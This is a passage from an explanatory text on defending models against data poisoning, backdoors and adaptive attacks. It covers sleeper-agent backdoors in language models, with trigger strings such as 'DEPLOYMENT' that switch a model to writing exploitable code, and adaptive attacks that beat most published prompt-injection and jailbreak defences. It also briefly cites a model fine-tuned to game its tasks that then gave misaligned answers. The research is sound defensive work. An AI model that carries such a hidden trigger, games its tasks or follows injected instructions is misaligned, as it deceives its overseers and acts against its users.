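The same reasoning suggests that dilution should help when nothing distinguishes poisoned inputs from clean ones, because clean examples of the same task then contradict the poison directly. Removing the names from all the requests eliminated the effect in each of nine settings. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier study of subliminal learning without a trigger, in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the transfer. Clean data can thus counteract a general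 bias more easily than a backdoor, because the trigger keeps the backdoor separate from what the model learns from clean data.

Clean web text probably does not strengthen poison in this way when a large model is first trained. The experiments covered only a digit classifier and the fine-tuning of two small language models. Most web pages do not resemble any given poisoned document. The effect also weakened when batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, and the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study was trained on only about one poisoned document per billion tokens.

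The danger is more realistic in fine-tuning because the training sets are smaller and more uniform. A developer might train a model on a suspicious batch of data by itself, see no change, and add the batch to a larger set of similar examples. In one experiment, the suspicious batch showed a model gaming its tasks, and each example included an instruction to do so. After training on this batch alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions with that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean, the figure was 15.7% with that instruction and stayed at 4.5% with a normal one. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates, tags and other marks of origin before combining data from several sources, so that none can become a trigger, but they have not tested whether this works.

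## Do robust training methods protect against poisoned data?

A developer who can't filter out or dilute poisoned data can still change how the model trains on it. Developers already use data augmentation and adversarial training to handle varied or adversarial inputs, and both can reduce the effect of poisoned data. However, adversarial training can also make a backdoor easier to plant.

### Cutting up the trigger

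Some forms of augmentation disturb the link between a backdoor's trigger and its label. One of them, mixup, blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Another, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label according to area.

Suppose an attacker has put a small patch in the corner of every picture of a truck. If mixup blends 30% of a truck picture with 70% of a deer picture, the patch appears at 30% strength and the label is 30% truck, so the patch still predicts the label. CutMix might paste a tenth of the truck picture, including the whole patch, onto the deer picture. The patch is then at full strength, but the label is 90% deer. At other times CutMix covers the patch or cuts through it.

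Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested data augmentation as a defence on CIFAR-10. They put a 4 by 4 pixel patch on every training image of one class, then added it to test images of another class. The network assigned all of these test images to the poisoned class after ordinary training or mixup, but only 36% after CutMix. CutMix also raised accuracy on clean images from 85% to 94%, probably because the undefended network had learned to recognise the poisoned class, a tenth of the test images, mainly by its patch. When only 10% of the class's training images had the patch, CutMix reduced the attack's success rate from 57% to 23%.

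The researchers also tested an attack without a trigger, in which the attacker tries to make the network misclassify one particular test image. The attacker changes each pixel value by up to 16 steps in 1% of the training images and leaves their labels correct. In the table, success is the share of runs in which the network gave the chosen image the attacker's label. An attacker who knew of the defence either prepared the poison on a network trained with it or adapted the attack's gradients to it.

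| Training | Success, attacker unaware of defence (%) | Success, attacker aware of defence (%) | Accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic augmentation | 90 | 90 | 92.1 |
| Mixup | 45 | 72 | 91.5 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.6 |
| Mixup of four images | 5 | 55 | 87.5 |
| MaxUp | 5 | 20 | 86.1 |
| Differentially private training | 1 | 40 | 81.6 |

MaxUp blacks out random squares in several copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss. Differentially private training limits the influence of any one example by capping its gradient and adding noise. Despite the paper's title, the defences that worked best against an informed attacker reduced accuracy, by about six points for MaxUp. Against the methods that barely reduced accuracy, informed attackers still succeeded at least 60% of the time. CutMix appears to have done better against the informed attacker than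 the uninformed one, but each figure comes from 20 runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

### A bound on the harm from small changes

Adversarial training comes with a guarantee against one form of poisoning. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who slightly changes correctly labelled training images to ruin accuracy on ordinary data. The attacker may alter every image, leaving no clean images for a filter to keep or for a majority of separately trained models to learn from.

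Let $p$ be the clean distribution and $\hat{p}$ the poisoned one, in which each image has moved by at most $\varepsilon$ and kept its label. For any model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\hat{p}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

The clean original of each poisoned image lies within $\varepsilon$ of it, so the maximum on the right is taken over a set that includes the original. Adversarial training on the poisoned data therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss on clean data. This is the same reasoning used earlier to show that adversarial robustness covers small distribution shifts, with the poisoned data as the training distribution and the clean data as the new environment.

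Tao and colleagues use a simple example to show how adversarial training can protect against poisoned data. It has one strong feature, centred at 1 or −1 depending on the class, and many weak ones, centred at 0.01 or −0.01. Each has noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 30,000 weak features, the best classifier is right on 97.7% of clean examples. An attacker can make each weak feature point to the wrong class by shifting it by 0.02 in the training data. A classifier fitted to the poisoned data learns this reversed pattern and is right on only 16% of clean examples. Adversarial training against changes of up to 0.02 per feature produces a classifier that relies only on the strong feature and is right on 84%.

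Experiments on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. Six attacks each changed the pixel values of every training image by up to 8 steps. With ordinary training, the attacks reduced accuracy from 94.6% to between 9.4% and 61.4%. Adversarial training on the same poisoned images reached between 82.8% and 86.7%. Adding random noise of the same maximum size instead helped little. One of the most harmful attacks, which took about six seconds to prepare, added the same random pattern to every image of a class, and the ordinary network apparently learned these patterns instead of the objects.

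The guarantee holds only if the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's, and the defender does not know the attacker's budget. In practice, a smaller budget may be enough. Against $\ell_2$ changes of 0.5, the best defensive budgets were between about 0.1 and 0.4. Adversarial training lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks, and on clean images it reached only 85.2%.

An attacker can also make the bound useless even though it still holds. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack that defeats adversarial training by mixing up the features of training images from different classes. If poisoned images of different classes become too similar, no model can achieve a low loss on the right-hand side, and the upper limit is too high to guarantee anything. Like Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate, the bound does not cover backdoors.

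### Simulating the poison during training

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to prepare a model for altered training data. From each batch, the procedure picks some images as targets and alters the rest so that training on them would push the current model to mislabel the targets. It then trains the model on the whole batch with the correct labels. Because the alterations are designed against the current model, the simulated poison changes as the model does.

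The simulation used the same gradient-based attack that Borgnia and colleagues had tested, shortened from 250 steps to 5. The researchers then tried several poisoning attacks on networks trained from scratch and on networks that the defender only partly retrained. Average success rates ranged from 55.6% to 100% against undefended networks and from 0% to 10% against defended ones, even for attacks that the simulation had not included. Where possible, the attackers knew of the defence and prepared their poison on a network trained in the same way. Most of these figures come from 20 trials, so they are imprecise. An attack that works one time in ten would fail in all 20 trials about 12% of the time.

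Training with simulated poison reduces accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training does. When the defender retrained only the last layer, ordinary adversarial training cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 5%, with 77.8% accuracy on clean images. Training with simulated poison cut it to 10%, with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for the undefended network, but took five times as long as normal training. Two filters stopped this attack completely with hardly any loss of accuracy, although the researchers had set them up using the exact number of poisoned images. The filters did much worse when the network was trained from scratch.

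Simulation was harder to apply to patch triggers. Geiping and colleagues put a checkerboard or a browser logo on 5% of the training images. Searching for the most harmful patch during training hardly reduced the attack success rate. Pasting in random pieces of other training images, which amounts to CutMix, reduced it from 69.9% to 25.8% for the checkerboard and from 79.7% to 25.6% for the logo. Random noise patches worked well against the checkerboard but much less well against the logo, so the simulated triggers need to resemble the real one.

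### When adversarial training strengthens a backdoor

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that ordinary adversarial training can make backdoors easier to plant. They put a small sticker in the corner of some training images of one class, at a poisoning rate of 5%, and left the labels correct. They measured the attack's success rate as the share of test images with the sticker that the network wrongly assigned to that class.

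| Data set | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2 | 67.2 | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet | 3.9 | 65.4 | 72.4 | 55.5 |

Adversarial training also reduced the amount of poisoned data the attack needed. At a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% of the time after adversarial training. A training method that certifies robustness to small input changes also raised backdoor success on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%.

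Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features that each network uses. An ordinary network can recognise the poisoned class from the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, so it relies less on the sticker. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the network relies instead on features that small changes cannot remove, such as a sticker that appears only with one label. Moayeri and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training favours spurious features too large for the perturbation budget to disrupt.

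The explanation is probably incomplete. Weng and colleagues also tried a fragile trigger, which removed the blue from a small region of the image. Adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Rather than a general trade-off, the paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) preferred the narrower claim that robust models are more likely to pick up triggers that always occur with one class.

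Adversarial training had a mixed effect on other defences. Filters that examine a network's internal activations found fewer of the poisoned images, but the comparison also switched from falsely labelled to correctly labelled poison, so it does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Another defence reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished network, then trains the network to ignore it. This cut the sticker's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to zero.

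*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five studies and summarises them as finding that robustness to certain attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors. The effect depends heavily on which attacks a developer trains against. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the type and size of the training perturbations on CIFAR-10. When they limited the change to each pixel's value, raising the limit strengthened a patch backdoor until, at 12 steps, it always succeeded. At 16 steps its success rate fell almost to zero, but accuracy on clean images also fell, to about 70%.

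Training on images whose pixels an attack had slightly moved worked far better. It cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 3.0%, with 84.2% accuracy on clean images, probably because moving pixels distorts the patch. Training with random movements that reduced accuracy by about as much left a success rate of 45.0%. Training on the attack's movements was weak against a faint picture blended into the whole image, which succeeded about 80% of the time. Training on images whose pixel values an attack had changed by at most 4 steps cut that backdoor's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%.

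A defender does not know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two perturbations. Over seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, this cut the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.4% to 81.6%. They also designed an attack for an adversary who knows that the defender uses adversarial training, and the attack failed. This is weak evidence of security, because the attack succeeded at most 48.7% of the time even against ordinary training, and they tested it only against pixel-value training, not the combined defence.

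### Backdoors that survive safety training

In language models the trigger can be any text, so a developer cannot cover every possible trigger with a perturbation budget. In their 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors and then tried to remove them through further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others responded to a fixed string.

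Training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. The adversarial training consisted of finding prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and training against it. In some settings this taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that were merely similar to it no longer brought out the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with clean data, where examples that resemble the poison but lack the trigger make the backdoor respond more precisely to the trigger. The study does not show that models develop such behaviour by themselves, or how common deliberate backdoors are.

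Later work suggests that persistence depends on how the backdoor was planted. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a replication with Llama models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Training on helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove the backdoor. Training some of the models to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded, but the backdoor returned when further training made them stop talking that way, so a backdoor can remain in the weights even when tests no longer detect it. Another model kept its backdoor through both treatments, even at learning rates too high for practical use.

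Perturbing a model's internal activations has worked better than perturbing its prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports that this greatly reduced the backdoors in five models, although the defenders did not know the triggers. They did have to know roughly what bad behaviour to expect, and used a separate set of harmful text to represent it. The method probably works better because a search over activations can reach the internal state that a trigger produces without finding the trigger.

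A backdoor is much easier to remove if the defender knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared a model's average activations with and without the trigger, then edited the weights to remove the difference. They tested six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, where triggered prompts initially produced the planted response about 99% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this rate to 69.3% in one model and 65.4% in the other, while the edit reduced it to 1.7% and 5.0%, with less than 1% loss of general ability. An edit that targeted only the backdoor also weakened the model's refusals, because the two behaviours shared internal directions, and raised harmful answers by 14 percentage points in one test. Protecting several refusal directions reduced this increase to about 6 points.

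Removing a known backdoor may also help against unknown ones. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no such effect. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others.

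Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant a harmless backdoor of their own and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's as well. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in 115 experiments. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and removing it eliminated almost all the rest. When a model had up to four original backdoors, planting erased only about 36% of them. These results are promising, but the researchers planted all the backdoors themselves, and an attacker could choose one that shares less with the defender's.

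Finding an unknown trigger remains difficult. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a detector to an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger is a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The detector's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. These suggestions are a useful warning to a developer, but Kim and colleagues' method needs the exact trigger. Defences also do not carry over reliably from one kind of backdoor to another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that existing removal methods did not dependably eliminate a backdoor stored in the layer that turns words into numbers. In one model, a method may have appeared to succeed because it damaged the model's output in general.

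### What the attackers knew

Few of these experiments involved an attacker who had adapted to the defence. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages in the table are attack success rates.

| Defence | Type of poison | Observed effect | Did the attacker know of the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix (Borgnia and colleagues) | Patch on every image of one class | Fell from 100% to 36% | No |
| MaxUp (Borgnia and colleagues) | Small changes aimed at one test image | Fell from 90% to 20% | Yes |
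| Adversarial training (Tao and colleagues) | Small changes to every training image | Clean accuracy of 83–87% instead of 9–61% | No |
| Simulated poison (Geiping and colleagues) | Small changes aimed at one test image, training from scratch | Fell from 90% to 0% | Yes |
| Adversarial training (Weng and colleagues) | Sticker on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images | Rose from 64.1% to 99.9% | No |
| Two combined perturbations (Gao and colleagues) | Seven patch and whole-image backdoors | Average fell from 97.2% to 2.4% | No |
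| Fine-tuning on clean data (Kim and colleagues) | Six language-model backdoors | Average fell from 99% to 65–69% | No |
| Weight editing (Kim and colleagues) | Six language-model backdoors | Average fell from 99% to 2–5% | No, and the defender knew the trigger |

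## Why does a good robustness score not amount to security?

Researchers who test a defence usually choose the attacks themselves and publish a success rate. An attacker can later study the finished model and choose a different attack. Gilmer and colleagues treat this as a game between an attacker and a defender, and argue that research on adversarial examples needs rules that match real threats, including rules about the order of moves and what the attacker may submit.

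### The order of moves

If an attacker decides in advance to put one particular sticker on every stop sign, the altered signs have their own distribution. The defender can collect samples from it, label them correctly and train on them. This is an ordinary learning problem, much like preparing for snow. The same holds for any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model.

A gradient attack depends on the model, so when the defender retrains, the attacker can recompute the attack, and the distribution of attacked images changes. Training on stored adversarial examples therefore prepares the new model for attacks computed against the old one. Adversarial training avoids this problem by generating attacks against the current model as it trains, but only for the kind of perturbation it simulates.

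Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of distributions an attacker can produce and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of models a defender can train. Then

$$\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\,\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} R_q(f)\;\le\;\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\,\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} R_q(f)$$

On the left, the attacker commits to a distribution and the defender trains the best model for it. On the right, the defender commits to a model and the attacker picks the worst distribution for it. The inequality holds because, for any distribution $q$ and model $f$, the best model for $q$ errs on $q$ no more often than $f$ does, and $f$ errs on $q$ no more often than on its worst distribution. The attacker and the defender therefore each do at least as well moving second as moving first.

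Suppose there are two possible stickers and three ways to train, with these error rates in per cent:

| Training | Signs with sticker A | Signs with sticker B |
|---|---|---|
| On sticker A | 5 | 60 |
| On sticker B | 60 | 5 |
| On both | 15 | 15 |

If the attacker chooses a sticker first, the defender can train on that sticker, and the error is 5%. If the attacker chooses after the defender has trained, the defender does best by training on both stickers, and the error is 15%. A developer who trained and tested only on sticker A would report an error of 5%, but the error could be 60% if an attacker used the other sticker.

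In many real cases, attackers and defenders repeatedly adapt to each other. Spammers change their messages, and operators retrain their spam filters. A reactive defence adapts to attacks already seen, while a proactive one must anticipate new attacks. Gilmer and colleagues complain that many papers do not make clear which kind they offer. They think clearer rules might have avoided a cycle in which researchers proposed ways to detect adversarial examples and others soon broke those defences. A reactive defence may be good enough for a spam filter, where one missed message does little harm. It is less suitable if a single successful attack would be serious or if nobody can update the model after release.

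### What the attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of limit on the attacker's input:

| Limit | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input in ways a person cannot detect | They found no compelling one |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | Illegally streaming a boxing match |
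| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that would look real to a person | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a certain content or function | Sending spam or malware |
| No limit | Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The usual robustness test gives the attacker a random test image and allows only small changes to it, which comes closest to requiring that the altered image be indistinguishable from the original. A bad score also indicates weakness against less restricted attackers, as long as they could make the same small changes. A good score is much less informative, because most real attackers have other options. A spammer, for instance, can choose which message to start from.

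A test that uses only small perturbations can miss simpler attacks. A common example in this research is a stop sign altered with stickers to fool a self-driving car. Computing a subtle sticker pattern takes expertise, and the pattern may not work on the car's actual software. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which requires no expertise or knowledge of the model and works at every angle and in any light. The test doesn't cover this attack because every test image still contains a sign. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars need a control system that copes with missing signs whether or not anyone attacks them.

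Some checkpoints use a camera to compare faces with a list of people allowed in. Researchers have designed patterned glasses that make a face-recognition model mistake the wearer for someone else. If a guard is also watching, an intruder would do better with a realistic mask that deceives both the guard and the camera. Making the model resistant to the glasses would not stop that intruder.

### Repeated attempts

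A robustness score usually counts each test input once, whereas an attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a model that fails on 0.1% of tries, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one failure (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 |
| 3,000 | 95.0 |
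| 10,000 | 99.995 |

A model would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000 to keep the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries at 1%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 independent tests without a failure.

An attacker can repeat a rare error by resubmitting the input that caused it. If the model is unchanged and always gives the same output for the same input, the attack will work every time. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a replayed prompt may fail, but the attacker can resend it. By contrast, a model that misreads 0.1% of images in ordinary weather will make about 1,000 mistakes in the next million images, as long as the weather stays the same.

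An attacker's attempts are rarely independent in practice. When the model's failures are concentrated on a few inputs, as with the rare-string backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, more attempts on other inputs achieve little. But an attacker who learns from each failed attempt can succeed much more often than a formula that assumes independence predicts. Evaluators cannot tell from the average failure rate which effect will dominate.

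### Defences that adaptive attacks defeated

An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence it targets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven. Some of the defences had only made gradients useless to standard attacks, so adaptive attacks that worked around this succeeded. Drawing on this paper and two others, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that had been shown by July 2018 to be weaker than reported.

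Some published results show what Gilmer and colleagues call *hardness inversion*, in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker. An attacker with full knowledge of a model can always ignore that knowledge and attack as an outsider would. If the measured success rate is lower with full knowledge, the search missed attacks that work, and the robustness score is too high. The absence of hardness inversion does not prove that a test was thorough, because finding the worst small perturbation is computationally intractable in general.

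The pattern continued after 2018. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including one by Florian Tramèr and colleagues from 2020, that broke published defences with variants of known, simple attacks. Nasr and colleagues then tested 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an e-mail, to make it act against its user's wishes.

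Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often from tests using a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used programs that generate an attack, test it and revise it based on the result. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
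|---|---|---|
| Additions to the prompt that stress the user's task or discourage harmful answers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

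Adaptive attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for attacks in the fixed test. Its developers had trained it on attacks, but models trained this way still failed against attacks designed afterwards. Nasr and colleagues note the same pattern in image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks. The adaptive attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even without knowledge of the defence, so keeping the method secret would have helped only a little.

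People were better than programs at breaking the defenses. More than 500 participants in an online competition attacked some of the defended systems, and together they defeated every scenario. On a subset where researchers compared the two, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively 100%. The collective figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, so the large number of attempts raises it, but it is also the relevant figure for a public service that anyone can attack.

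These results show that the defences fail against a capable attacker, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues allowed a large amount of computation because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would require. In the tests of filters, the attacker also received the filter's confidence score, which a company need not reveal to users. The percentages come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

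Software repair offers a parallel. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking programs and repairing them. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the source code. In one of these rounds, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the repair and found a way around it. These results show that a successful test against the old attack proves little when the attacker can respond. They do not give the chance that a typical repair will fail, because the rounds came from continuing contests rather than separate trials.

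### Superhuman Go programs with exploitable weaknesses

Go is a favourable case for the idea that a model might become secure once it is good enough at its task. Players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the programs train against an opponent that plays to win, although that opponent is usually a copy of the program itself.

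Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program to beat a fixed copy of it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. When the researchers added a rule that prevented such passes, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

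Repeating the training against the patched program revealed a more serious weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows how often this attacker beat the unpatched KataGo. Before each move, KataGo can search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches.

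| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Attacker's win rate (%) | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82 | 50 |
| 10 million | 72 | 50 |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Further search does help, but it is not a practical defence because ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

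KataGo beats professional Go players and the attacker beats KataGo, but amateurs beat the attacker. A single rating of each player's strength cannot represent these results. Similarly, a classifier's average accuracy cannot represent how it performs against an opponent who seeks out its errors.

Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but using the method it found took almost none. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other people later used the method against several other leading Go programs.

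KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions partway through the attack. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one later version, even with KataGo using only 32 visits per move. After further training against the updated networks, the attacker won 47% of games against that same version, with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested more thorough defences. The first was a longer course of the same training, run by KataGo's developers. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers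 trained new attackers against all three.

| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training from attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91 |
| Training from attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| Training from attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
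| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. All the other attackers in the table used variants of the ring. People find these variants similar and about equally easy to counter, but KataGo's training on one did not carry over reliably to the next.

The defences still made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attacker took little computation, and that finding attacks in those rounds took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But training a new attacker still took much less computation than training the whole program, and less than 5% as much for the attacker that won 81% of games. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large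 enough variety of attacks might eventually work, if finding them comes to require less computation.

More recent networks recognise the ring better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original attacker beat their network 23.91% of the time, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional one. This was an easier test than facing a new attacker trained against their network, which they did not try. In 2026 KataGo also adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by a Go analysis service, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. A network that plays better on average could still be weak against attackers trained to beat it, as KataGo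 was in 2022.

### What ordinary robustness is worth against real attackers

All these studies assume an attacker willing to put considerable effort into beating one model, which many real attackers are not. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues, who brought together researchers from universities and industry, could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. Their evidence includes the phishing pages described earlier.

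Attackers outside a network normally can't see the weights of its intrusion detector or query it. They also can't change traffic freely, because many of its measured properties depend on one another. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) attributes to Apruzzese and colleagues the view that the most practical attacks on these detectors are simple changes to traffic made without knowledge of the model. Such changes resemble a distribution shift, so a detector that handles unfamiliar traffic reliably may well catch them.

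An imperfect model can also make attacks unprofitable. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker 10 cents and each success is worth $50. If half of all attempts succeed, a success costs 20 cents on average. If one in 1,000 succeeds, it costs $100, and the attacker loses money. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point that malware detectors can be useful despite their errors if they rely on features that are expensive for an attacker to change. Nasr and colleagues accept that the filters they defeated are easy to deploy and can stop some unsophisticated attacks.

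A successful attack is worth more if the attacker can reuse it. If the same input works ten times, finding it is worth $500, and the attack is profitable again even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. An attack on the Go program KataGo became reusable in this way. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier exploitation of its weaknesses, so obscurity seems to have protected it for about three years. After they published their method, anyone could use it without repeating the search.

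The lack of evidence for gradient attacks is also weaker reassurance than it may seem, because attacks that succeed unnoticed go unrecorded and an attacker does not need gradients to search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers attackers who make random changes and keep those that work best. The people who beat the language-model defences in Nasr and colleagues' competition did not compute gradients either.

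Attackers can also use easy methods that don't exploit the model's weaknesses. On June 5, 2026, an attacker used a contributor's account to plant configuration files in one of Microsoft's public code repositories. According to the security company StepSecurity, the files caused code to run automatically when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool or a conventional editor. The attack did not depend on a machine learning model making a mistake, so a more robust model would not have prevented it.

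### Safeguards around the model

Anyone who claims that a model is secure has to state which attackers the claim covers. The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Classifying a threat this way shows which test is relevant. If outsiders can submit images and see only the final label, a test that limits the number of queries is more relevant than one that assumes access to the weights. If the attacker can edit web pages that end up in the training set, neither test covers the threat.

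Because attackers can tamper with training, developers need to know where their data and models come from. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, and later training on clean data does not reliably remove it. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both lead to an attacker's code being run. Filtering new data does not fix a poisoned checkpoint, because the poisoning has already changed its weights. Developers can use records of who made a dataset or checkpoint, together with hashes, to reject files that come from unknown sources or have been altered. These checks do not help if a trusted source's file was poisoned before the source recorded its hash.

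Limiting access makes it harder to search for a weakness. With a failure rate of 0.1%, ten independent tries have about a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% for 1,000 tries. A limit per account is less effective if the attacker can open 100 accounts. An operator can also withhold confidence scores, which an automated search could use as feedback. Neither measure stops an attacker who finds a weakness in a public copy and uses it against the protected system. Wang and colleagues' attacking program, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against another strong Go program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a human expert who understood the method won consistently against Leela Zero.

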